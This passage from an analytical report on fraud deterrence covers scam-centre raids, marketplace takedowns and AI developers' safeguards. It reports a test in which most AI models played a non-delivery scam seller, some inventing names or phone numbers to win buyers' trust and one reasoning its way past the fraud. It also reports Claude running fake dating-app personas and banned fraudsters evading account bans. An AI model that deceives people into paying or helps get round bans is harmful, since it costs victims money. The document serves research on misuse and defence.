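|---|---|---|---|
| Fall 2013 to late 2016 | 1.8 million | 37 | 49,000 |
| Late 2016 to January 2020 | 0.7 million | 38 | 18,000 |

The rate of reports fell by about 60 percent after the raid. This figure compares only the averages before and after, so it's unclear whether calls stayed low throughout or fell almost to zero and then recovered. People may also have stopped reporting a scam they had heard about many times.

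The US indictment came 23 days after the raid and named five Indian call centers as well as the 56 people, according to TIGTA's *Inspector General Comments on Indictment of Alleged IRS Phone Fraud Scammers* (2016). It followed a three-year investigation. Nobody can separate the effects of the raid and the indictment with these totals, though reports first dropped before the indictment.

The immediate fall looks like incapacitation, since hundreds of callers had lost their workplace overnight. The longer fall is harder to explain that way, because police arrested fewer than one in ten of the workers they detained, so most were probably free to find similar work well before 2020. Some may have been deterred from doing so, and fear of a raid may have deterred other call-center owners from staying in business.

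Some organizers were not deterred. The alleged leader left India after the raids for Dubai and Bangkok. Indian police arrested him when he flew back to Mumbai in April 2017, and two days later the IRS issued another warning about phone scams, according to Don't Mess With Taxes (2017). A separate indictment alleges that call centers around Ahmedabad, some 300 miles from Mumbai, defrauded Americans from at least 2013 until May 2018. Their owners almost certainly knew about the raids, yet they apparently continued for another 19 months.

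A few operators may have caused a large share of the losses. In January 2020, the operator of an Indian call center pleaded guilty in an American court and admitted to causing losses of $25 million to $65 million. If most of that came from tax calls, it would be a large part of the $80 million that all victims of the tax scam had reported. Jailing such an operator could prevent more fraud than detaining hundreds of callers, at least until someone else learned to run a business of the same size.

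The totals also leave out displacement. A caller who switched from posing as a tax official to posing as a police officer or Social Security official would drop out of TIGTA's count while still committing fraud. So the raid probably reduced one scam for years, but the 60 percent figure is not an estimate of how much it reduced impersonation fraud overall.

In an earlier total from TIGTA, about 6 in every 1,000 people who reported a call had also paid. The share was about the same in the reports added between then and January 2020, and the average payment was still about $5,000. These figures give no sign that public warnings had made the scam less convincing, so a drop in calls is the more likely reason that reports fell. But this is weak evidence, because many of the later reports also date from before the raid.

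### Takedowns of attack services

Researchers have better data on another cybercrime, the denial-of-service attack, which floods a website or internet connection with so much traffic that it stops working. Services called booters sell these attacks for a few tens of dollars a month to customers who need no technical skill. Sensors on the internet can count many of the attacks directly, so researchers don't have to rely on victims' complaints.

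Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, tested whether police action had reduced the number of attacks, using five years of measurements and the booters' own reports of customer use. They used a statistical model to estimate how many attacks to expect each week and looked for changes after each police action. Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, studied an international operation that began in December 2022, using millions of attack records, visits to the seized websites, and conversations on forums and Telegram.

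| Police action | Effect on attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests | Short-lived fall | About two weeks |
| Sentencing | No widespread effect | – |
| FBI operation against 15 booters, December 2018 | Fell by about a third | At least ten weeks |
| First wave of takedowns, December 2022 | Fell by 20 to 40 percent | At most about six weeks |
| Second wave, May 2023 | Almost none | – |

Court sentences had no broad effect because attackers in one country ignored punishments in another, according to a summary by Glasgow City of Science and Innovation. Most booter operators in earlier research cited in the summary were unconcerned about the police. This fits the broader evidence that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity.

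The effect of the 2018 operation lasted longer because the operation removed many services at once. But *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) examined five months of traffic at a major internet exchange and two internet providers and found only a temporary fall in attacks. One booter soon reopened at a new web address.

Booters found it harder to reopen after 2022. Those that came back under new addresses attracted 80 to 90 percent fewer visitors, even though their sites closely resembled the old ones. This hurt their operators badly, but it did not reduce attacks for long because customers could go elsewhere. According to *Taking Down Booters*, a Light Blue Touchpaper post about the research, two major booters survived both waves of takedowns and stayed about the same size.

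If the first wave reduced attacks by 30 percent for a full six weeks, it prevented about 3.5 percent of a year's attacks. Keeping attacks 30 percent lower all year would take about nine equally effective waves, but the second wave had almost no effect.

Police also targeted customers. They set up fake booter websites to make anyone shopping for an attack wonder whether the seller was a police officer. Earlier, Britain's National Crime Agency had bought search advertisements telling people who looked for booters that the attacks were illegal. Collier and colleagues found that while the advertisements ran, attacks on British targets stopped growing but attacks on American ones continued to rise. The agency had not jailed these customers or closed the services they wanted, so incapacitation cannot explain the difference. This is some of the clearest evidence of deterrence in cybercrime, although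 it compares only two countries and something else might have changed in one of them.

A booter's customer who wants to knock a rival offline may lose interest after reading a warning, but someone who makes a living from fraud would lose income by stopping and already knows that fraud is illegal. Warning advertisements seem more promising for potential money mules, who often live in the same country as the police and may not realize how serious the offense is. A bank or police force could test this by showing warnings in some cities to people who search for ways to rent out an account, then comparing the number of new mule accounts there with the number elsewhere.

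Fake sellers run by police might deter professional fraudsters better than warnings do. Fraudsters buy mule accounts, stolen data and laundering services from strangers, so police could pose as some of the sellers. Every buyer, including those the police never contact, would then have to spend time checking suppliers or risk losing their money.

### Can a treaty reduce cybercrime?

Attackers ignored foreign sentences partly because foreign police could not easily reach them. The 2001 Convention on Cybercrime commits countries to pass similar laws and help one another investigate. A 2017 study by Hui, Kim and Wang, summarized in HKUST (2017), tested the treaty's effect on denial-of-service attacks with data from 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. Countries began enforcing the treaty at different times, so the researchers could compare countries that were enforcing it with countries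 that were not.

Enforcement reduced attacks by at least 11.8 percent. Countries that had opted out of some of the treaty's provisions on international cooperation saw no similar effect. Passing a law seems to have done little to reduce attacks unless foreign police would help enforce it. In Becker's terms, cooperation raises the probability of punishment, while a law that nobody can enforce abroad raises only the official penalty.

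The researchers also found that attacks shifted to countries outside the treaty. Attackers apparently chose their targets partly by the risk of getting caught, as Becker's model predicts. Because of this shift, the fall in attacks in member countries overstates the worldwide benefit.

A fraudster who changes countries needs a new way to collect the money, so the change is harder than it is for someone redirecting an attack. The data are also nearly 20 years old. For both reasons, the 11.8 percent can't be used as an estimate for fraud. The condition attached to the result is more useful, because many scam groups sit in one country and defraud people in others. A treaty can threaten these groups only if the host country's police act for foreign victims.

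In October 2026, police in Vietnam's Thanh Hoa province charged 88 foreigners and one Vietnamese citizen over romance scams run from a rented hotel. The group targeted people in Japan, China, Taiwan, the United States, India and South Korea. According to *Cambodia's Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry's Global Spread* (Le, 2026), it avoided Vietnamese victims and staff to reduce the risk of arrest. Local police still caught the group after about four months.

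### Raids on scam compounds

The hotel group's equipment and data had come from Cambodia, whose government began a crackdown on scam compounds in July 2025. By August 2026, the government said it had investigated 793 suspected sites, raided 624 of them and eliminated large-scale scam operations.

Some independent evidence suggests a real change. Blue Dragon, an organization in Vietnam that helps trafficking victims, told reporters that calls from trafficked people had fallen drastically, though not to zero, and that it had no doubt some compounds had closed.

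Amnesty International's findings were much less favorable. It identified 86 compounds operating in April 2026, up from 53 a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Cambodia scam centres persist despite crackdown, report says* (2026). The government had intervened at only 24 of the 86, according to AsiaOne's *Amnesty says Cambodia scam centres still operating despite crackdowns* (2026). The higher count doesn't establish that the industry grew. Compounds were splitting into smaller operations, some in residential areas, so more sites could contain fewer people, and Amnesty may have become better at finding them. Its count also came four months before the government announced success.

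However, some scam operations continued after that announcement. In late September 2026, after another police operation against scam centers, police in Phnom Penh showed journalists AI software for manipulating images. The prime minister repeated that the large compounds were gone but offered little new evidence, according to ABC News' *Cambodia says it has dismantled scam compounds* (2026).

Much of the industry has moved. Le reports that bosses relocated to hotels, restaurants and apartments, within Cambodia and in countries as far away as Croatia and Nigeria. Sri Lankan police arrested more than 1,000 foreigners over alleged cybercrime in the first months of 2026. Researchers and officials there attributed the increase to Chinese syndicates leaving Cambodia and Myanmar for a country with easy visas, good telecommunications and weaker enforcement. The equipment in the Thanh Hoa hotel is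 direct evidence of a move, whereas the rise in arrests could reflect greater police attention.

The workers are moving too. Since authorities acted against Chinese-language recruitment channels, researchers at Humanity Research Consultancy, a British group, have seen more people post résumés on Telegram. The résumés list the languages the applicants speak, the countries they have targeted and the size of the teams they have managed. If the raids had deterred many managers, we would expect them to look for other work, but these managers lost a workplace and wanted a similar one.

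The raids may have made fraud more attractive to workers left stranded without money or papers. Le reports that scam bosses try to recruit these workers because they already have the skills, and that some consider returning to scam work. Ugandan survivors said that others who had returned home in debt later took scam jobs in Madagascar that came with a joining bonus. Raids might therefore prevent more fraud if workers were also given a flight home, debt relief and legal work, because they would then have a better alternative to scamming.

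### Did moving make fraud more expensive?

Moving a scam operation seems cheap. Ngo Minh Hieu, an anti-scam investigator in Vietnam, estimates that setting up a 15-person operation there costs less than $4,000. Operators once had to understand money laundering, steal account databases and build a team from scratch. They can now buy data, scripts and laundering services on Telegram and get secondhand phones and computers.

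The $4,000 setup cost is small compared with what a fraud team can take. Police estimate that the Thanh Hoa group took nearly $2 million in four months, which is about $22,000 for each person charged, or $5,600 a month. At that rate, a 15-person team would collect $84,000 a month and recover its setup costs in less than two days, before paying wages and launderers. Seizing phones and computers therefore does little damage. A raid costs the operator much more through lost working time. If the team needs a month to reopen, it loses takings worth 21 times its setup costs.

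The effect on operators' costs could go either way. Job advertisements increasingly seem to attract willing applicants rather than trafficking victims. An advertisement from October 2026 offered $4,000 to $5,000 a month for a model to work 12-hour night shifts in Pakistan, probably on video calls for romance scams. That monthly salary exceeds Hieu's estimate of the cost of setting up an entire office. Operators who used to rely on forced labor may now pay more for workers, which would make them easier to deter when revenue falls. But small offices in apartments don't need the guards and walls of a compound, and their operators probably pay fewer bribes.

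Moses Ngeth, a Cambodian security analyst, collected 4,991 scam job advertisements posted on Telegram between 2023 and 2026. Advertisements like these could help settle whether enforcement raises fraudsters' costs. If it does, similar jobs would pay more after the raids than before, and more in countries with heavy enforcement than elsewhere. The jobs compared would have to be the same, since a model hired to appear on video calls earns far more than someone who sends text messages.

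### Closing the marketplaces

Guarantee marketplaces let small operations buy what they need by holding a buyer's payment until the seller delivers. On May 13, 2025, Telegram banned thousands of channels and usernames belonging to the largest, Huione Guarantee, after researchers had traced billions of dollars in sales to investment scams. Telegram also banned the channels of a rival, Xinbi Guarantee.

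The ban closed Huione's marketplace but barely interrupted the trade. Payments to Huione fell almost to zero, while payments to another marketplace, Tudou Guarantee, soon matched Huione's earlier volume. CryptoSlate's *Dark market activity on Telegram persists despite $27B Huione ban* reports these figures from Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency. Huione had already bought 30 percent of Tudou in December 2024, according to The Hacker News' *Tudou Guarantee Marketplace* (2026).

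Huione's payment business even benefited, because many sellers on Tudou used Huione Pay to receive and store money. Huione Pay's transaction volume rose by 50 percent before settling at about 10 percent above its old level. Daily payments into Xinbi rose 90 percent as it returned to Telegram, according to TRM Labs' *How Telegram's Ban on Huione and Xinbi Has Reshaped the Guarantee Services*. Tudou and Xinbi together were soon handling close to $2 billion a month, and the trade as a whole was larger than ever, according to a Wired report that Schneier quotes in *Telegram Hosting World's Largest Darknet Market*. Not all of that money came from fraud, since the marketplaces also sold other illegal services, but the trade was almost entirely displaced rather than reduced.

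In October 2025, the US Treasury sanctioned the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate, and its chairman, Chen Zhi, over an alleged scam empire, The Record reports. Britain did the same. Chinese authorities consider Huione a subsidiary of the group, according to a commentary from RUSI, a British security think tank. In early 2026, Cambodia announced that it had arrested and extradited Chen and, later, Li Xiong, whom the Chinese authorities called a pivotal figure in Chen's enterprise.

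In January 2026, Tudou began closing its Telegram groups. Infosecurity Magazine's *Scam Marketplace Tudou Guarantee Shutters Telegram Ops* notes that Tudou had processed an estimated $12 billion since 2023, and that the closure followed the American and British sanctions. Telegram had by then stopped acting against such marketplaces, so Tudou's operators may have closed the groups because they feared they would be next, which would be deterrence. They might instead have lost people or money they needed, which would be incapacitation. Either way, Tudou's gambling business continued.

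Sellers could move to another marketplace, so deterring the owner of one did little to deter the people who traded on it. Xinbi became the largest marketplace, with $35 million in transactions a day and more than half a million users, according to RUSI. Elliptic's Tom Robinson said in January that about as many marketplaces were operating as before.

Then, in September 2026, the United States sanctioned the Xinbi marketplace, obtained a warrant to seize its Telegram channels, and took $52.8 million from 52 cryptocurrency wallets, according to Reddick (2026), in *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy*. The United States also sanctioned the developer of Xinbi's payment app and the maker of a messaging app that its sellers allegedly used. More than 4,600 sellers were on the platform at the time.

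The seizure equaled about a day and a half of Xinbi's transactions, but a much larger share of its income, because most of the money it handles belongs to other people and it earns only a fee on it. The seizure also gave sellers reason to doubt that Xinbi could keep their deposits safe, which is the main service a guarantee marketplace provides.

Xinbi responded by announcing a switch from Tether's dollar-linked cryptocurrency, which Tether can freeze, to one that is harder for authorities to seize. The switch might protect the marketplace from another seizure, but it could also drive away customers. When sellers of counterfeit software lost the ability to take card payments a decade earlier, they could not survive on less familiar payment methods. Scammers are more used to cryptocurrency than those sellers' customers were, so the switch may go better for Xinbi. Robinson expected Xinbi to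 try to relaunch and thought the sanctions would make that very difficult.

This operation has a better chance of raising fraudsters' costs than the Telegram ban did, because it hit the channels, the money and the suppliers at once. It is too recent to judge by transaction volumes, which could also mislead. If sellers moved to private chats, the visible trade would shrink even if fraud did not. If launderers raised their prices, fraudsters might pay more to launder the same amount.

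The launderers' fee would be a better measure. In the worked example, if disruption raised the fee from 30 to 60 percent, the human caller would lose 54 cents per contact, while the AI caller would still make 86 cents.

Launderers seemed to have enough capacity in the months after the Prince Group sanctions. The average time they took to clear a large transaction fell to 1.6 minutes in the last quarter of 2025, according to Yellow's *Chinese Networks Now Handle 20% Of Crypto Laundering, Chainalysis Reports*. Bloomberg Government reports that the number of active wallets in Chinese-language laundering networks had grown from a handful a few years earlier to nearly 1,800. RUSI's Tom Keatinge attributes the growth to China's limits on moving money abroad. Wealthy people who want to get around those limits supply launderers with funds, and will keep doing so whatever happens to scammers. That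 demand may keep laundering cheap even when police close a marketplace.

### Caning in Singapore

Singapore tested much harsher punishment by introducing caning in late 2025 for scammers and people who help them (Singapore Police Force, *Caning for Scams and Scams-related Offences*). The first half of 2026 is the first full half-year in which offenders could expect caning.

Scams did fall. Police recorded 14.4 percent fewer cases than in the first half of 2025, and losses fell 17.9 percent, according to Xinhua's *Singapore scam, cybercrime cases fall 17.9 pct in H1* (2026). But most of that fall had happened before 2026. Subtracting the first half of 2025 from the annual total gives the second half:

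| | Cases | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 19,644 | S$500.2 million |
| Second half of 2025 | 17,664 | S$412.9 million |
| First half of 2026 | 16,821 | S$410.6 million |

Cases fell by 10 percent during 2025 and by another 5 percent in the first half of 2026. Losses hardly changed after the end of 2025. The figures for the second half of 2025 are approximate because police have since reclassified some of that year's cases. Still, there is no sign that the decline sped up once caning began.

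The police credit measures other than caning. *Over $410m lost to scams in first half of 2026* (Chua, 2026) reports that the police ordered Apple, Google and Meta to adopt protections against scams, and disrupted more than 47,000 phone lines and 37,500 WhatsApp lines in six months. These measures take away fraudsters' tools, which could reduce scams even if caning deterred nobody.

Victims still lost S$90.8 million to official-impersonation scams in those six months, more than to any other type except investment scams. In 94 percent of the cases, the fraudsters phoned the victim while posing as local officials or as staff of a bank, phone company or financial institution. A caller in another country has little reason to fear caning unless police there cooperate with Singapore. The threat is more realistic for a mule in Singapore, so it might reduce the supply of accounts without deterring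 the gangs that rent them.

Judges and the government in Singapore disagree about how to sentence young mules. In September 2026, the High Court gave several of them probation and community sentences. The government responded by announcing a law to reinforce deterrent sentences, including for young offenders, according to CNA's *'Not the time to go soft'* (2026). The law's effect should appear first in how many people are willing to hand over their accounts and how much they charge. If neither changes, the law will have led to heavier punishment for young mules without making fraud more expensive.

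## Can AI developers make fraud more expensive?

AI developers can make fraud slower and harder, especially for people with little skill, but nobody has yet shown that their safeguards cause organized groups to quit. Developers have described several fraud operations that they cut off, but have not published what those operations did next. In a November 2026 test, most of the models tested took part in a simple scam when asked, at a cost of a few cents or less per payment.

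The worked example of the two callers gives a rough upper limit on what developers could achieve. If they kept AI away from fraudsters altogether, the AI caller, who spends 10 cents per contact, would have to hire people at $1.50 per contact. Profit per contact would drop from $1.58 to 18 cents, and banks could then eliminate it by cutting takings another 11 percent. In practice, developers can only make AI harder to get or less useful, so the real effect would be smaller.

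### What bans and identity checks cost a fraudster

A refusal delays the fraudster until they find a model that will help. Developers can also look for signs of fraud across many conversations and close the accounts involved. The fraudster then loses the accounts, any credit on them, and working time until new ones are ready. Identity checks make each new account more expensive.

If AI developers required the kind of identity check that online banks use, forging an identity that passes would cost about $34, based on figures from the detection company Socure. The AI caller makes $1.58 per contact, so the developer would have to close the account within about 21 contacts to wipe out the profit. If the account lasts for 1,000 contacts, the check adds only 3.4 cents to the cost of each.

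Developers already close accounts in large numbers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). These bans were for violations of all kinds, and one operator can hold thousands of accounts, so the total doesn't show how many fraudsters lost access or for how long.

### Will a model run a scam when asked?

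In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026), who works at the security company F-Secure, tested whether hosted models would handle a scammer's conversations with victims. Squire told each of ten models to act as someone giving away patio furniture on Facebook Marketplace. The buyer has to pay for delivery in advance, either the full $70 or $35 with the rest due on arrival. In the real scam, the furniture never arrives. Squire wrote plain instructions that didn't use the word "scam" or try to disable the models' safeguards.

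The same model played the buyer, as one of four characters. The credulous buyer only needed to know where to send the money. The "progressive" buyer also wanted a delivery date and stable terms. The cautious buyer disliked paying in advance but would accept a reassurance such as a split payment. The guarded buyer would not pay a stranger without some way to find them again. Each model had 30 conversations with each buyer, 1,200 in total. No real person took part and no money changed hands.

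The buyer paid in 737 conversations (61 percent), typically by the third turn. In the table, "played" means the model neither refused the task nor stopped selling to warn the buyer.

| Model | Refused or warned | Agreed to be paid on delivery | Buyer paid in advance | Paid, share of those played | Paid, share of all 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi (Moonshot AI) | 13 | 4 | 99 | 93% | 83% |
| Muse (Meta) | 55 | 1 | 58 | 89% | 48% |
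| DeepSeek | 1 | 2 | 104 | 87% | 87% |
| GLM (Z.ai) | 0 | 10 | 102 | 85% | 85% |
| Nemotron (Nvidia) | 0 | 1 | 92 | 77% | 77% |
| GPT (OpenAI) | 0 | 29 | 90 | 75% | 75% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 0 | 12 | 89 | 74% | 74% |
| Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0 | 41 | 78 | 65% | 65% |
| Opus (Anthropic) | 7 | 88 | 25 | 22% | 21% |
| Grok (xAI) | 120 | 0 | 0 | – | 0% |

Kimi did best in the conversations it played, but a fraudster would care more about the last column, where DeepSeek and GLM lead because they almost never refused. Muse drops from second place to eighth in that column.

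The three easier buyers paid in 87 to 92 percent of conversations, and the guarded buyer paid in 21 percent. Some models persuaded the guarded buyer by inventing a name or phone number, so real buyers can't treat such details as proof.

Running both sides of all the conversations cost $18.12, or about 2.5 cents per payment. A scammer would pay only for the seller's side, which cost less than half a cent per payment for DeepSeek, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM, and about 13 cents for Opus. Even 13 cents is under half a percent of a $35 payment, so a model that usually declines to take the money adds almost nothing to a fraudster's computing bill. The refusals hurt a fraudster more if each failed conversation uses up something scarce, such as a reply from a real buyer.

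### Why refusal rates mislead

How often a model refused did not reliably predict whether buyers lost money. Kimi refused the task nine times and Opus three times, yet buyers paid Kimi four times as often as Opus. Five models never refused or warned anyone, and their success rates ranged from 65 to 85 percent. Most of Opus's buyers kept their money because the model kept selling but agreed to wait until delivery for payment. Sonnet and GPT did the same with nearly every guarded buyer, but they took money from most of the others.

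Agreeing to payment on delivery has an advantage over refusing, which turns away honest sellers as well as fraudsters. Many honest people charge for delivery, and a model can't know whether the furniture will arrive. An honest seller loses little by waiting until delivery to be paid, while a fraudster who has no furniture gets nothing. Squire therefore recommends that tests of fraud measure what happens to the other person's money.

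Recognizing the scam did not reliably stop a model either. In 472 conversations, the seller's messages or readable reasoning showed that it recognized a possible scam, but the buyer still paid in 133 of them. In one of these, which gave the paper its title, Sonnet reasoned that the arrangement was legitimate because the model intended to deliver the furniture, which did not exist.

Squire wrote the buyers to want the furniture and be willing to pay for delivery, and told them they were in a simulation, so the 61 percent does not estimate how many people would pay. The same model also played both seller and buyer, which makes a model look like a better swindler if it is a trusting buyer and safer if it is a suspicious one. In one conversation, Muse as the seller warned about scams, Muse as the buyer dismissed the warning as manipulation, and the seller then resumed selling and got paid. A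 person might well have listened to the warning. Squire suggests giving every model the same buyer in future tests.

The models' behavior may also have been slightly better than in real use. In 90 of the 934 conversations with readable reasoning, the seller's reasoning included a suspicion that the situation was staged. But neither problem accounts for the main result, that eight of the ten models played the seller in almost every conversation.

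### How much do models help with planning?

A fraudster may also want advice, scripts or forged documents. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of this help models provide. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and developed the tests with police and policy experts.

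The tests covered romance scams, impersonation of chief executives, and identity theft. Each was a series of 12 requests that followed a crime from planning, through contact with the victim, to expanding the operation. Only some series stated a criminal purpose. The researchers ran 20,088 tests on 14 models. An AI model graded the answers from 1 to 6 on how usable the material was and, separately, on how much the information improved on a web search.

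Most answers gave little help. 88.5 percent were refusals or too generic to use, and only 5.6 percent contained material a criminal could use immediately. On the information scale, 67.5 percent were refusals or no better than what experts would expect from a basic search, and 7.5 percent gave detailed guidance. The information scale depends on the experts' judgment because the researchers did not compare the models with people who searched the web.

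Safeguards made a large difference. Two of the models were open-weight models with their safeguards removed, and 22.5 percent of their answers were ready to use, four times the overall rate. Greater ability probably does not explain this, because both models were small and larger or newer models did not generally score higher.

The safeguards worked less well against impersonation than against more technical crimes. When requests stated a criminal purpose, the average score for usable material was 1.17 for identity theft, which is close to complete refusal, and 1.62 for impersonating a chief executive, which still means mostly refusals or general information. Mai and colleagues suggest that models are worse at separating harmful requests from legitimate ones when the task is to persuade somebody. For example, a message from an executive asking for a payment is ordinary business if the executive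 really sent it.

These results look more reassuring than Squire's, but the two tests measured different things. Mai and colleagues asked for knowledge and materials, much of which fraudsters can already get from each other, while Squire asked for labor, the main expense in a fraud that depends on long conversations. The UK tests also used models from 2024 and 2025, covered only text, and involved little effort to get around the safeguards.

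### What did banned fraudsters do next?

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a fraud that relied on the kind of friendly conversation that safety filters missed in Gressel and colleagues' test. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps, advertised them as fully human, and used Claude to play many of the people on them. Users paid to keep matching and sending messages. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI characters talked with at least 25,000 people. Claude handled about 2.36 million messages, or roughly 94 for each person.

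The studio still paid about one real person for every three AI characters to make live video calls and do other things that Claude could not. Another company's model suggested replies for these workers to send.

Claude stayed in character in nearly all the conversations that Anthropic sampled. Nothing in a conversation showed that the user was paying because of a lie, so Claude had little reason to refuse. Anthropic could see far more by looking across accounts. It banned the studio's accounts and warned the other AI companies whose models the studio used.

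OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes similar bans from ChatGPT. Two of the banned groups were very likely in Cambodia. One ran a fake dating agency for Indonesian men and was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. The other posed as law firms and as the FBI's complaint center, and offered to recover money that people had already lost to fraud. This group used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages.

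OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) announced a ban on a third network, also apparently in Cambodia, which OpenAI had investigated after a tip from WhatsApp. The network ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams at the same time, and may have been in contact with hundreds of targets. A group that runs several kinds of scam can drop one and continue with the others, so a safeguard aimed at a single kind would probably shift the group's efforts to other scams.

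Neither company has published what these groups did after the bans. OpenAI took steps to make it harder for the third network to return, but it has not reported whether the network tried. The groups may have shut down, opened new accounts or moved to another model. The bans interrupted their work, but there is no evidence that they deterred the groups from further fraud.

Users banned for reasons other than fraud have often come back. Anthropic banned a platform that gave biology researchers access to Claude in countries where the company doesn't offer it, and the platform's operator regained access within days. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, which was using Claude's answers to train its own models, the traffic quickly moved to a second set of accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes how an influence operation that probably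 came from Russia returned. Some of these users had far more money than a typical fraud gang, but a large scam compound can also afford spare accounts, and there is a trade in them. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), offenders now get anonymous access to paid models through professional intermediaries and automated sign-ups, which can even lower their costs.

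The effect of bans depends on how often they happen and how long each one keeps the fraudster offline. If a gang loses three working days to each ban, one ban a month costs it about a tenth of its takings, while one a week costs it over 40 percent. Like a shortage of mule accounts, bans mainly incapacitate the gang for a few days at a time. A gang that already has spare accounts may lose no time.

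### Consent checks and watermarks

A voice-cloning company can require proof that the speaker agrees to be cloned. For example, it can ask the speaker to read a new sentence aloud and check that the voice matches the recording the customer wants to clone. An honest customer can do this in seconds. Someone who wants to imitate a stranger's grandchild using a few seconds of audio from a social media video can't get the grandchild to read the sentence. Like payment on delivery, the check hinders fraudsters much more than honest people.

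In *AI Voice Cloning* (2025), the American consumer organization Consumer Reports assessed six voice-cloning products. With four of the products, its researchers could easily clone a voice from publicly available audio. None of the four had a technical way to confirm the speaker's consent. The companies may have tightened their checks since. The assessment did not measure how many fraudsters used the products or what they did when a product blocked them.

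Even if every voice-cloning company checked for consent, people could still run voice-cloning software themselves or buy the kits that INTERPOL found on criminal marketplaces. For example, Anthropic found a user in Iran who had used Claude to set up a system for making propaganda in the cloned voices of three writers.

A watermark is a signal that a developer builds into its model's output. In audio, it can be a slight change that software can detect but people don't hear, and in text, it can be a statistical pattern in the choice of words. The mark doesn't make a fake more expensive to produce, and it can cut the fraudster's profits only if a phone company, messaging app or bank looks for it and blocks or labels the call. If the mark also identifies the account that made the recording, it could help police find the fraudster.

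Because developers deliberately add watermarks to AI-generated voices, software that looks for a watermark should wrongly flag fewer human voices than software that judges whether a voice sounds artificial. But a watermark shows that AI made the voice, not that the caller is lying, so the software would also flag people who have a good reason to use an artificial voice.

A voice without a watermark may still be AI-generated, since fraudsters can choose software that doesn't add one. Suppose half of the AI caller's voices carry a watermark and phone companies block all of those calls. The fraudster's takings fall from $1.68 to 84 cents per contact, which still leaves a profit of 74 cents. The fraudster can then recover the lost takings by switching entirely to unmarked voices. Watermarks could even help the fraudster if the public learned to trust any voice without a warning label.

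### Can a fraudster simply use another model?

A fraudster needs only one adequate model that will do the work. If nine developers stopped all fraud on their models and a tenth did not, fraudsters could all use the tenth's model. Open-weight models make this worse, because a developer can't ban anyone from using a copy on their own computer, or take it back. In Squire's test, buyers paid the six open-weight models in 76 percent of conversations and the four closed ones in 40 percent. Some fraudsters would not need an open-weight model, since buyers paid GPT, a closed model, 75 percent of the time.

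Other kinds of offenders have already switched. The biology platform that Anthropic banned used another company's model for requests that Claude would refuse. OpenAI reported that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister, and that ChatGPT refused. The user's later reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

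But if switching had no drawbacks, fraudsters would have little reason to put up with bans. The dating-app studio paid intermediaries for access to Claude even though it could have downloaded an open-weight model, presumably because it expected Claude to do the job better or with less work. The trade in criminal AI also suggests that switching has drawbacks. Most offenders can't build their own models, according to Security Affairs' *Google*, and Xanthorox, which its sellers advertised as a private criminal AI, actually ran on commercial and open-source tools.

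Switching to an open-weight model can also mean worse results. In the UK tests, the most helpful of the altered open-weight models scored an estimated average of 3.26 for usable material when requests did not state a criminal purpose. A score of 3 means a draft that still needs work. A practiced fraudster can finish the draft, but a beginner may not know what is wrong with it. The test result fits forum members' complaints that open-weight models are slow and hard to run.

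The AI caller in the worked example would still profit unless the loss of quality cut takings by at least 94 percent. Beginners and small operators may have margins as thin as the human caller's, so we should expect safeguards to deter them well before they deter a scam compound.

Any such effect may also shrink with time. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls 13-fold a year. At that rate, if a safeguard made AI ten times as expensive for fraudsters, falling prices would offset the increase in about 11 months. Better open-weight models would also reduce the loss of quality. Developers would then have to keep improving their safeguards to impose the same cost.

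Researchers and developers have studied how models behave in tests, how many accounts developers ban, and what forum members complain about. This is decent evidence that safeguards cause offenders trouble, but nobody has measured whether fraud attempts fell after a developer tightened its safeguards.

Resale prices could be a better test of whether bans and identity checks make access expensive. Hughes and colleagues found forum threads about reselling credit for OpenAI's models, so researchers could compare resellers' prices with the official price. A large markup would suggest that these measures make access expensive, while a discount would suggest that resellers can still get accounts or credit cheaply. Developers could also report how soon banned fraud groups return and how many people those groups contact afterwards. They may already have some of this information, because they look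 for returning users to ban them again.

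## Which defenses should come first?

Closing the accounts that receive stolen money should come first, because losing an account costs a fraudster about the same however cheap AI conversation becomes. Banks should also hold risky payments while they check where the money is going, and companies can immediately start verifying requests by calling back on known numbers. No defense has strong evidence that it deters AI-enabled impersonation fraud, so this order rests partly on reasoning about fraudsters' costs and profits and on evidence from other crimes. There are also serious arguments for putting policing, AI safeguards or broader social changes first.

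### How to compare defenses

A defense cuts fraudsters' profits for longer if it raises a cost that AI isn't pushing down. Safeguards can make AI more expensive for fraudsters to use, but AI is getting cheaper so quickly that the added cost soon shrinks. Fraudsters also need usable bank accounts and launderers they can trust with the money, and these are unlikely to get cheaper that fast.

It also matters whether a gang pays for each contact or each payment. The gang can make up for blocked calls by dialing more numbers, but closed accounts limit how many payments it can collect.

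Fraudsters get around many defenses by targeting another bank's customers or switching to cryptocurrency. Payment controls therefore rank higher if every bank adopts them and they cover transfers to crypto exchanges.

Some defenses take much longer to work than others. A company can require callbacks this week, while payee checks in Britain took about four years to spread from the largest banks to other firms. If an investigation lasts a year, the gang can keep profiting until it ends.

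Honest people also bear costs, such as delays, false alarms and refusals. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, propose a way to weigh these costs against the harm prevented. By their measure, an intervention does more good than harm if this product is greater than 1:

(number of misuses / number of honest uses) × (harm of a misuse / value of an honest use) × (share of misuses caught / share of honest uses caught) × (effect on a misuse / effect on an honest use)

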